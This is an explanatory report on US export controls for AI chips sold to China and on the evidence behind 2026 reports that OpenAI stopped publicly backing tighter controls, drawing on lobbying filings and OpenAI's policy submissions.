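# OpenAI's silence on China chip controls in 2026

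## How the United States controls sales of AI chips to China

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, spent much of 2025 openly asking Washington to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 20 October 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the company had stopped asking, shortly before Congress was due to fight over new limits. By mid-November, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls, according to *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* (Kasanmascheff).

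Chip controls are US rules that require a government licence to sell advanced AI chips, or the tools that make them, to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and grants the licences. BIS has rewritten the rules several times since October 2022, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them, so a call to "strengthen" them meant something different in March 2025 than it did in the autumn of 2026.

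### Why chips limit AI development

Training an AI model means running vast amounts of data through it, and inference means running the finished model each time someone uses it. Both require huge numbers of calculations done at the same time, and a few American companies, chiefly Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, design the best chips for this. TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies build the machines that chip factories need, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). China's own chips lag behind, and its factories cannot make enough of them.

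China's shortage of AI chips is hard to dispute, though its size is debatable. In June 2026, former National Security Council official David Feith presented estimates that the Chinese firm Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, against about 6.9 million for the United States (Feith 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). Feith was arguing for tighter controls, but Chinese developers also describe a shortage. At a summit in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and blamed the lack of compute, the processing power used to train and run models.

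Opponents of strict controls accept most of this but dispute the remedy. David Sacks, as the White House's AI czar, argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Washington to hand Huawei a protected home market. Some market data fit that worry. The Korea Times, in *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 percent to 21 percent in a single year. But Beijing has also contributed to this shift. When Washington allowed sales of one Nvidia chip to resume in 2025, the Chinese government told its companies not to buy it.

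### What a licence is

An export licence is permission for a particular sale. The seller files an application listing the chips, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS decides together with other government agencies. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the application unless the seller shows why the sale deserves an exception. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its facts and may approve or refuse it.

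A presumption of denial works mostly by discouraging applications. When BIS moved some chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it forecast about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

Case-by-case review also gives whoever runs the bureau considerable discretion. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, pushed staff to approve exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, sometimes over other agencies' objections. This is a secondhand account of one outlet's reporting, but it shows why some members of Congress want limits written into law, which an official cannot relax.

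### How the rules measure a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. The control list defines it in the technical notes to entry 3A090, which covers AI chips:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each one counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's result merely by quoting its speed in another number format. If the results differ between formats, the highest one counts.

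Manufacturers' published speeds already include the factor of 2, so in practice one multiplies the published figure by the bit length. There is one trap. Nvidia often advertises a speed that assumes half the numbers in a calculation are zeros and can be skipped, which doubles the figure. The regulation uses the undoubled one. On that basis, at 8 bits:

| Chip | Published speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
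|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | about 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | about 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

Since October 2023 the entry has covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, with lower limits of 2,400 and 1,600 for chips that pack enough performance into each square millimetre. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay outside all three limits. Its TPP is just below 2,400, and the 1,600 limit applies only to chips with more performance per square millimetre than the H20 has. The last column shows how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which often decides how well it runs a finished model. On this measure the H20 comes close to the H200, despite having less than a sixth of its TPP. Feith gives that bandwidth as the reason the H20 is useful for deploying AI on a large scale. A rule based only on TPP would not account for it,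 but the January 2026 rule tests both.

### From October 2022 to the H200 decision

The United States introduced its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, under President Biden. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for certain advanced chips, computers containing them, and items bound for supercomputers in China. It cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces. A year later, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2023), BIS replaced the original criteria for which chips were controlled with simpler ones. It also extended the controls to chips going to other countries for companies with headquarters in China.

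Biden's last step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The rule never operated, because BIS announced in May 2025, under President Trump, that it would not enforce it. BIS did not replace the rule for a year and a half. Feith argues that this accidentally created a loophole, because the Diffusion Rule had absorbed the older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign branches. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy the Blackwell chips that the firm still could not buy in China. BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

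The Trump administration reversed its policy on direct sales to China within a year. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, even though the published thresholds did not cover that chip, and in July it lifted the block (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It published no new regulation for either step. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, and of AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government (JD Supra). Blackwell chips remained banned.

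### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, moves a chip from presumption of denial to case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, but the B200 exceeds them.

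To get that treatment, the seller has to certify a long list of things. The main ones are these:

- Sales to China will not delay any American customer's order, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American users.
- Exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will come to no more than half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will check every shipment before it leaves, though it may test a sample of each batch.
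- The buyer is not a military user, will screen its own customers, and will disclose those in China and seven other places who will use the chips remotely.

An application with neither these certifications nor a promise to supply them before export is reviewed under the presumption of denial. The cap of half of US sales is looser than it may sound, because it counts all sales since the chip first reached American customers and rises with each new one. Khawam put the resulting ceiling at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

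The 25 percent charge is an import tariff, imposed alongside the BIS rule but not part of it. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The BIS rule offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States after testing there, and keeps the presumption of denial for chips shipped from anywhere else. A chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer therefore has to enter the United States first, where the tariff applies. The government may have chosen an import tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but critics have still questioned its legality.

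Critics have questioned whether anyone can check the certifications. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be permissive, enforceable and safe at once. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the terms to Congress in February, saying Nvidia would have to live with them.

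### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

These controls applied to chips that cross a border. A Chinese company could also rent time on chips in another company's data centre, in Malaysia for instance, without importing them. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale quotes the guidance in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

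The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and closed much of that gap. It uses the term "super intelligence" chips because a presidential order substituted "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, added up across all the chips in use. By the figures in the table, that is about 758 H200s or 333 B200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of 750 H200s.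 An operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several data centres if they function as one network.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, is exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced processors made at foreign factories, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

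Licence applications under the data-centre provision get case-by-case review, so this too is not a complete ban. Its legal basis may be harder to defend than its aim. BIS maintains that the rules had prohibited such rentals since 2023, a position that is hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier guidance and that The National Law Review mocks in *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS also announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Companies still reacted at once. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Blackwell chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

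### What the licensing records show

Export licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control statute to publish the applications for Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Hindustan Times gives the exact number approved as 879,868 in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

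The records show that BIS approved about a quarter of the chips requested between December 2025 and May 2026, a total very close to the ceiling Khawam had estimated in March. The Straits Times reported in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four companies as linked to China's military, and together they account for about 31 percent of the approved chips.

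The records mark approved orders as "not shipped", and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that none of the approved chips had left by May. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India, in *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping H200s to China. This is partly due to American caution, but Beijing had also told its technology companies to pause their H200 orders, perhaps to protect Huawei or to hold out for something better. The records are therefore good evidence of what the Commerce Department was willing to allow, but not of how much compute China gained.

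### How a chip bill gets into the defence bill

BIS can change its rules quickly. The export control statute exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments, and the January rule took effect on the day it appeared. Congress can restrict the bureau only by passing a law, and few standalone bills are enacted. One of the chip bills cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 but still had not become law in November.

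The usual route is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Members attach other measures to it because few of their colleagues are willing to vote it down. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for example, which gives BIS its main authority over chips, was part of a defence bill. Two decades earlier, Congress used another defence bill to move control of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

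Members can add a measure to the bill at several stages. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each draft a version, and their members can add provisions as they do. When a version reaches the full chamber, other members propose amendments, often hundreds. The managers, who are the committee's chairman and its senior member from the other party, gather the amendments that nobody seriously opposes into a managers' package, which the chamber can adopt in one vote. A single determined objector can keep a measure out of the package. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking have jurisdiction over chip controls, so the managers will normally want those committees' leaders to agree before they include such a measure.

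In the last stage, negotiators merge the House and Senate versions of the bill. Sometimes a formal conference committee does this, but in recent years the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees have more often done it in private talks with the party leadership. They can drop a provision that one chamber has already passed, as they did in the 2025 bill with the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips. They can also add text that neither chamber has voted on. Each chamber then accepts or rejects the whole bill, generally with no chance to amend it. This stage matters most to lobbyists because only a handful of people decide, and they need to know who will object.

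In election years the talks tend to run into the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November vote and the start of the new Congress in January. In October 2026, Politico reported that supporters of chip controls planned to push for them during that session and were counting on OpenAI's backing. The election on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. On 12 November, Senate leaders said the negotiators had no final agreement. Any chip bill that did not pass before the session ended, either as part of the defence bill or by another route, would lapse and have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

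## What was reported in October 2026, and on what evidence

According to Stan's article for The Next Web, Politico reported on 20 October that OpenAI had openly called for strict limits on chip sales to China for much of 2025. Politico also reported that congressional aides and lobbyists now said the company had gone quiet, and that the members of Congress who wanted new limits in the defence bill had counted on OpenAI's support in the lame-duck session.

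OpenAI's 2025 requests are partly on the public record. The claims about 2026 depend on anonymous sources cited by Politico, and The Next Web said it had not independently verified the report.

### What OpenAI had asked for in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI told the Trump administration that it supported keeping China under "strict export controls". That same month Axios reported that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, had been at the White House to discuss a memo of the company's priorities. These included "balanced" export rules for AI, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence in Washington. The two requests are compatible. The AI Diffusion Rule, still on the books that spring, covered sales to most of the world, so a company could want strict rules for China and easier ones elsewhere.

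By August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was expressing doubts about export controls. Windows Central's *I'm worried about China* quotes an interview he gave to CNBC a month after the administration let H20 sales resume. "You can export-control one thing, but maybe not the right thing," Altman said, adding that people might build their own chip factories or find other workarounds. In October 2025, according to Stan, OpenAI asked the White House to loosen some export rules for AI safety testing.

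Altman was not asking the government to drop the controls, and doubting that a policy will work is not the same as opposing it. But "much of last year" seems to overstate the period, since the clearest request dates from March and Altman was voicing scepticism five months later. If OpenAI's position did soften, the change probably began more than a year before the lame-duck session, and the bills of 2026 cannot fully explain it.

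### Who said OpenAI had gone quiet

The quotations come from two unnamed people, a congressional aide and a lobbyist. The aide told Politico that OpenAI's people "were with us on this" but that their position had since become "a bit more fuzzy". The aide also said, "Silence is doing Nvidia's work for it." The lobbyist gave a reason, saying "They got the message" and that there was "no appetite to challenge the president at this moment". Stan describes the wider group of sources as aides and lobbyists with direct knowledge of OpenAI's position, but does not say how many there were.

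The aide evidently wanted the bills to pass, since "with us" makes little sense otherwise. That gives the aide a motive to complain in the press, because embarrassment might bring OpenAI back, though it does not make the complaint false. A supportive company would normally call the staff who work on a bill, so they are well placed to notice when the calls stop. Talking to a newspaper also hurts their own side, which looks weaker when a prominent ally has drifted away. But they cannot easily know what OpenAI was telling other offices, or what its executives had decided among themselves.

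The lobbyist's remark deserves less weight because it concerns OpenAI's reasons. Outsiders can see that a company has stopped asking for something, but they usually have to guess why. This guess is at least plausible. In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three chip bills, so backing them would have meant disagreeing with the president's staff. OpenAI was also cooperating with the White House that summer. According to the Revolving Door Project, it supported and helped shape an executive order, signed on 2 June, that lets AI companies voluntarily submit models for cybersecurity checks before release. None of this shows that anyone sent OpenAI a "message" about chips, or that OpenAI acted on one.

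The summary of the report also differs from its sources' words. It says OpenAI "stopped pushing," which describes a company that has given something up. The closest thing to direct testimony about what OpenAI's officials were telling Congress is the phrase "a bit more fuzzy," which describes a position that is hard to pin down.

The claim that supporters had counted on OpenAI is believable, since they know best what they expected, but it does not show that OpenAI had promised them anything. They also had other possible allies. Semafor reported in August that three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, had written a letter demanding that House leaders put the bills in the final defence bill. Unlike those groups, OpenAI is a large American technology company and a major buyer of Nvidia's chips, so its support would have made it harder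 to present the bills as an attack on the industry.

OpenAI responded, according to Kasanmascheff's paraphrase, that effective export controls are part of its broader strategy for American leadership in AI. This general principle is compatible with almost any view of a particular bill. A company can favour "effective" controls and still think that a given bill would be ineffective, badly drafted, or not worth a quarrel with the White House. The statement also does not contradict the aide, because OpenAI could have kept its general policy while doing less to promote it.

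### What OpenAI's lobbying disclosures show

Federal lobbying disclosures may offer a way to check the anonymous accounts. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs lobbyists must file a quarterly report giving its total lobbying spending, the issues its lobbyists worked on, and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two* tells filers to "BE SPECIFIC" and to list each bill's number, title and sections of interest rather than just restate a general subject heading.

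OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) gives few details about the company's lobbying from October to December 2025. The company spent $890,000 and named four lobbyists. Under three general headings, it listed artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. It did not mention chips or export controls or name any bill, although Congress was deciding that autumn whether to keep the GAIN AI Act in the defence bill. OpenAI's lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House Office, and the Commerce and Labor departments.

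The quarters on either side look similar. The legislative tracking service Legis1 puts OpenAI's lobbying spending for July to September 2025 at $920,000 and presents copyright and infrastructure as the company's main concerns. OpenAI spent $1.02 million in January to March 2026, then a record for the company. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) lists the subjects as AI and copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure. The Revolving Door Project's list for that quarter adds privacy. Neither list includes export controls.

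These filings therefore cannot confirm that OpenAI retreated. A retreat would appear as lobbying on chip controls in 2025 and less of it in 2026, but the issues OpenAI listed at the end of 2025 show no sign of such lobbying. The company may have made its case mainly through public submissions and its executives' own conversations, or its lobbyists may have discussed chips and reported it as "artificial intelligence". The contact with the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, is consistent with the second explanation, but the department also works on AI standards and many other issues that matter to OpenAI.

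OpenAI's lobbying totals rule out a general withdrawal from Washington, so if the company was saying less about chips, it was saying more about other subjects. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million in April to June 2026, about a third more than in the last quarter of 2025 and within $50,000 of Nvidia's total.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, gave much more detail in its filing for April to June. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) names the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, along with the export control provisions of the coming defence bill. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying that quarter, and that its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the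 Commerce Department. Anthropic had also listed export controls in the first quarter, when OpenAI's reported subjects did not include them. This is modest evidence that OpenAI's lobbyists were doing less on the subject, since a company working hard on those three bills would probably name them.

Even Anthropic's filing does not show which side the company was on, because the form has no line for a position. A company trying to defeat the MATCH Act could write the same entry as one trying to pass it. Readers know about Anthropic's support for the bills only from its statements elsewhere.

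The disclosure system has other gaps that matter here:

- Spending appears as one total for the quarter, so nobody can work out how much of it went on chips.
- Filers name the chamber or agency they contacted but not the office. A call to a bill's sponsor and a call to its chief opponent in the same chamber look identical.
- A person counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20 percent of their time for the client on lobbying over a three-month period. A chief executive who rings a few senators will normally fall below that.
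- Outside lobbying firms file their own reports. OpenAI was paying one, Miller Strategies, in early 2026, and that firm's lobbyists would not appear by name in OpenAI's filing.
- A company that merely pays dues to a trade association, or receives its reports on legislation, has a passive role in the association's lobbying. OpenAI belongs to ITI, which opposed the chip bills, but membership alone would not make ITI's work part of OpenAI's disclosures.

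*Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, gives the rules on lobbyists, outside firms and associations. The two officials can query a report that looks incomplete, but they cannot enforce the law, which is the job of the US Attorney for the District of Columbia.

The filings also don't cover July to September 2026, the last full quarter before the Politico report. Reports for that quarter were due on 20 October, the day the story appeared. A filing for those months that listed the chip bills would show that OpenAI had talked to officials about them, but not what it said. One that listed only "artificial intelligence" would add little to the existing evidence.

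### The question on Slack

The coverage also caused some confusion inside OpenAI. Noam Brown, a senior research scientist there, shared an article on Slack about the company's shifting position on selling chips to China and asked, "What is our policy on chip exports?" OpenAI's policy leaders replied in the channel, according to The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy*.

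Brown was reacting to a news story, so the question does not independently confirm that story. Research scientists do not normally follow what their employer's lobbyists tell congressional staff, and Brown may have wanted the policy team to answer in front of colleagues. But the exchange suggests that OpenAI's position was not obvious even to a senior employee who cared about it, which fits the aide's word "fuzzy". Brown would have had less reason to ask if the company had been campaigning loudly for or against the bills.

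### What "quiet" could mean

A headline about a company going quiet may not distinguish between several kinds of behaviour. OpenAI might have opposed the bills, declined to endorse them, lobbied less for controls in private, or said less about them in public. It could have done any one of these without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

The October report contains no evidence that OpenAI opposed a bill. Neither of the people quoted accused it of lobbying against one, and the aide would have had good reason to mention any such lobbying. The closest thing to opposition is OpenAI's membership of ITI, but companies often belong to associations without sharing all their positions.

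The best-supported conclusion is that OpenAI had not endorsed the bills by October. The aide described its position as unclear, and OpenAI responded with a general principle, although one sentence of support would have settled the question. Two accounts from November, both reported by Kasanmascheff, are consistent with this. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had privately come out for tighter controls, and its unnamed sources said the company had been considering the measures for months. Semafor described OpenAI as reluctant at first. Months of deliberation would have made its position look unclear to people who needed an answer, whatever its reasons for waiting.

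It is plausible that OpenAI lobbied less in private, but this is harder to establish. The evidence comes almost entirely from the aides and lobbyists, because the disclosures do not show how much OpenAI lobbied on chips to begin with. The aide's "were with us" implies some earlier support, but that could mean anything from regular meetings about draft text to a friendly remark when someone asked.

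OpenAI's public statements are stronger evidence, and they do suggest that it was saying less. In May 2026 Lehane (2026) wrote to the four party leaders in Congress, urging them to work with the administration on a "strategic compute" supply that would let the government run advanced AI models whenever it needed them. The letter compares this supply to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and calls compute the most critical resource for a nation to determine its own future. It warns about adversaries but does not mention China, export controls or any of the chip bills. This is one letter about the government's own computers, so it may have left out export policy for innocent reasons. But it was an obvious opportunity to raise the subject, because Lehane was writing about the national security value of compute to people who would help decide what went into the defence bill. In the same quarter,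 Anthropic's lobbyists were discussing all three bills with Congress. OpenAI's policy framework of June 2026 did call for stronger export controls, but only in a single line that did not name China.

In the defence bill talks, declining to endorse a bill has a different effect from opposing it. An objection from a large company can give negotiators a reason to leave a measure out. Silence gives them no new reason, but it can leave existing objections with less opposition from within the industry. If OpenAI helped Nvidia, it was only in this limited way.

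## What OpenAI's own documents say about chip controls

OpenAI regularly published policy papers between January 2025 and September 2026, but they contain very little about chip sales to China. The company set out a detailed position once, in March 2025, in a proposal that would also have made it easier to sell chips to most of the world. It returned to the subject in one sentence in June 2026.

In July 2024 Altman called for a US-led coalition to stop authoritarian governments from taking the lead in AI, as Fortune (2024) reported. One of the four steps he proposed was a "commercial diplomacy policy" setting out export controls and rules for foreign investment. OpenAI kept that phrase and the idea behind it, that export rules should keep American technology from rivals and also help win customers for it.

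OpenAI's *AI in America*, an "economic blueprint" for policymakers dated 13 January 2025, contains the same pairing. The company wanted export policies that would let it share its most advanced models with allies and put limits on exporting them to "adversary nations". Both requests concern models; on chips, OpenAI wanted the United States to produce enough to lower the cost of compute.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

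The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on the same day, a week before it left office. The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), appeared in the Federal Register two days later. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for favoured destinations. It also covered the weights of closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, as OpenAI does with its leading models. The rule could therefore restrict OpenAI's exports of model weights as well as where it put its chips.

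Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes how the rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including the UK, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the new limits. About 120 other countries faced caps on the chips they could import. Adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could not import any.

The caps on countries in the middle were the contentious part. A Chinese buyer who cannot import chips directly may get them through a shell company in another country, and Anthropic supported the rule as a way to stop this. Nvidia and other technology companies strongly opposed the rule, according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*.

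The Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule, and a year for some provisions. The incoming Trump administration therefore had until the middle of May to keep the rule, change it or drop it. OpenAI made its proposals about halfway through that period.

### The March 2025 submission

On 13 March 2025 Lehane (2025) sent OpenAI's recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing President Trump's AI Action Plan. He proposed keeping the Diffusion Rule's three tiers but redrawing the lines between them:

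| Tier | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 18 allies, exempt from the new limits | Allies and any other country that commits to "democratic AI" and is unlikely to let chips leak; no caps |
| II | About 120 countries, with caps | Only countries with a history of letting controlled chips reach China or its partners; stricter security, and a route to Tier I |
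| III | China and other adversaries, barred | China and other countries under a US arms embargo; existing chip controls stay and could widen |

This would have greatly loosened the rules for most of the world. Lehane asked the government to "eliminate country caps on compute". The 18 original allies had no caps, so the change would mainly have helped the many countries he wanted to move into their tier. Buyers in countries left in Tier II could also have imported advanced chips if they met the Tier I security requirements and added further protections.

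Lehane described the plan in sales terms. The "total addressable market" was the whole world except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable" part was the countries that would prefer to build on American AI. He wanted to sign up as many of those countries as possible. He also wanted Washington to organise worldwide bans on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips, so his proposal would have restricted what China could sell as well as what it could buy.

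The request on sales to China itself takes up two sentences at the end of a section about three pages long. Lehane wrote that China and other embargoed countries "should continue to be subject to strict export controls", including the existing controls on advanced chips. He then suggested that the government "could" extend the controls to chips needed for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning, and to components used to make advanced AI chips and data centres.

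Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts many problems, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Producing those attempts is a form of inference, so a chip that runs finished models well is also useful for this training. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used the method to build its R1 model, which Lehane cited in the same submission as a sign that America's lead was narrowing.

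The difference between "should" and "could" had practical consequences. In March 2025 Nvidia was still allowed to sell the H20 to China, and keeping the existing controls would have let those sales continue. Extending the controls to chips for large-scale inference might well have stopped the sales, because the H20 has fast memory. OpenAI did not name the H20, and it used the weaker "could" when it suggested the extension.

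Asking for tighter rules on China and looser ones elsewhere is coherent, but the more chips American companies ship to third countries, the more there are to smuggle onwards or rent to Chinese users. Lehane's answer was to attach security conditions to the sales. Data centres in Tier I countries might have to refuse work for the military and intelligence services of China and other Tier III countries, and companies based in Tier I countries would have to control those data centres. He did not separately discuss ordinary Chinese companies renting chips abroad, which BIS restricted in November 2026, though he wrote more generally that China should have no access to "democratic AI systems".

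Lehane also wanted public money or other incentives to help companies develop "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which are features built into chips or servers that can enforce security rules. A Tier II buyer might have to accept them, among other protections. The idea is similar to the one behind the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are. But Lehane discussed the mechanisms as part of a plan to sell more chips to countries with a poor record, and he did not ask for a general requirement to install them.

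OpenAI gave the restrictive half of the plan less prominence in its publicity. In its public summary of the submission, OpenAI (2025) used the heading "An export control strategy that exports democratic AI" and promised to protect America's lead by updating the Diffusion Rule. The paragraph under that heading does not mention China. In an interview quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, Lehane described exports as leverage to "win the world" and compared the moment to 1944, when the United States built a global financial system on the dollar.

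OpenAI's position on the Diffusion Rule was somewhere between Anthropic's and Nvidia's. In May, the week Altman testified to the Senate, the Commerce Department confirmed that Trump planned to replace the rule with something simpler. OpenAI's proposed amendments became moot once BIS decided not to enforce the rule.

### Altman's doubts in August 2025

Altman's best-known remarks on chip controls come from a dinner with a small group of reporters in San Francisco on 14 August 2025. CNBC's account, published four days later, survives as a repost in Newsio's *OpenAI’s Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China’s next-gen AI threat* (2025). Someone asked him whether it would be reassuring if fewer GPUs, the processors used for AI, were reaching China. "My instinct is that doesn't work," he replied, according to Asianet Newsable.

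Some other outlets broadened Altman's answer. Buntz (2025), in *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China*, replaced "that" with "[export controls]", which turns an answer about how many chips reach China into a judgment of the whole policy. The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge* likewise described him as doubting that Washington's chip bans work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won’t hold back* kept CNBC's narrower claim that controls alone are probably not a reliable solution.

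The limited version is safer, although Buntz's change has some basis. Altman's remark about controlling "the right thing" was directly about export controls, and by itself it could support a wider set of controls like the one Lehane had suggested in March. But Altman also thought China could probably build inference capacity faster. Like his point about workarounds, that is a reason to doubt that any list of restricted chips would stay effective for long.

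So the chief executive was less confident in August than his policy chief had been in the March paper. OpenAI's next major submission to the White House was almost entirely about building faster in the United States.

### The October 2025 letter

On 27 October 2025 Lehane (2025) wrote to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, mainly about electricity. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 gigawatts in the United States, and Lehane asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year to close what he called the "electron gap". The Next Web reported in an October 2026 article that OpenAI had asked the White House to loosen some export rules, and this letter is almost certainly the source of that statement.

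The export request is on the eighth page, under a heading about removing obstacles to safety testing. Lehane asked BIS and the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (the State Department office that licenses military exports) to issue general authorisations for certain "exports" and "deemed exports", or to confirm that companies did not need authorisation. The request covered AI safety work in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other sensitive fields.

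If a company in California shares controlled technical information with a foreign employee, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Suppose OpenAI wants a foreign biologist on its staff to test whether a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen. The biologist may need to discuss controlled information, and OpenAI may then have to apply for a licence before the test can begin. A general authorisation would let vetted staff do such work without a separate application each time.

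"Loosen" is fair, since OpenAI was asking for fewer licence applications. But the October request concerned a different use of export control law and would not have let Nvidia sell any more chips to China. It is compatible with any view of the H20 or the H200, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI was starting to retreat from chip controls, though it can read that way in an article about chip sales.

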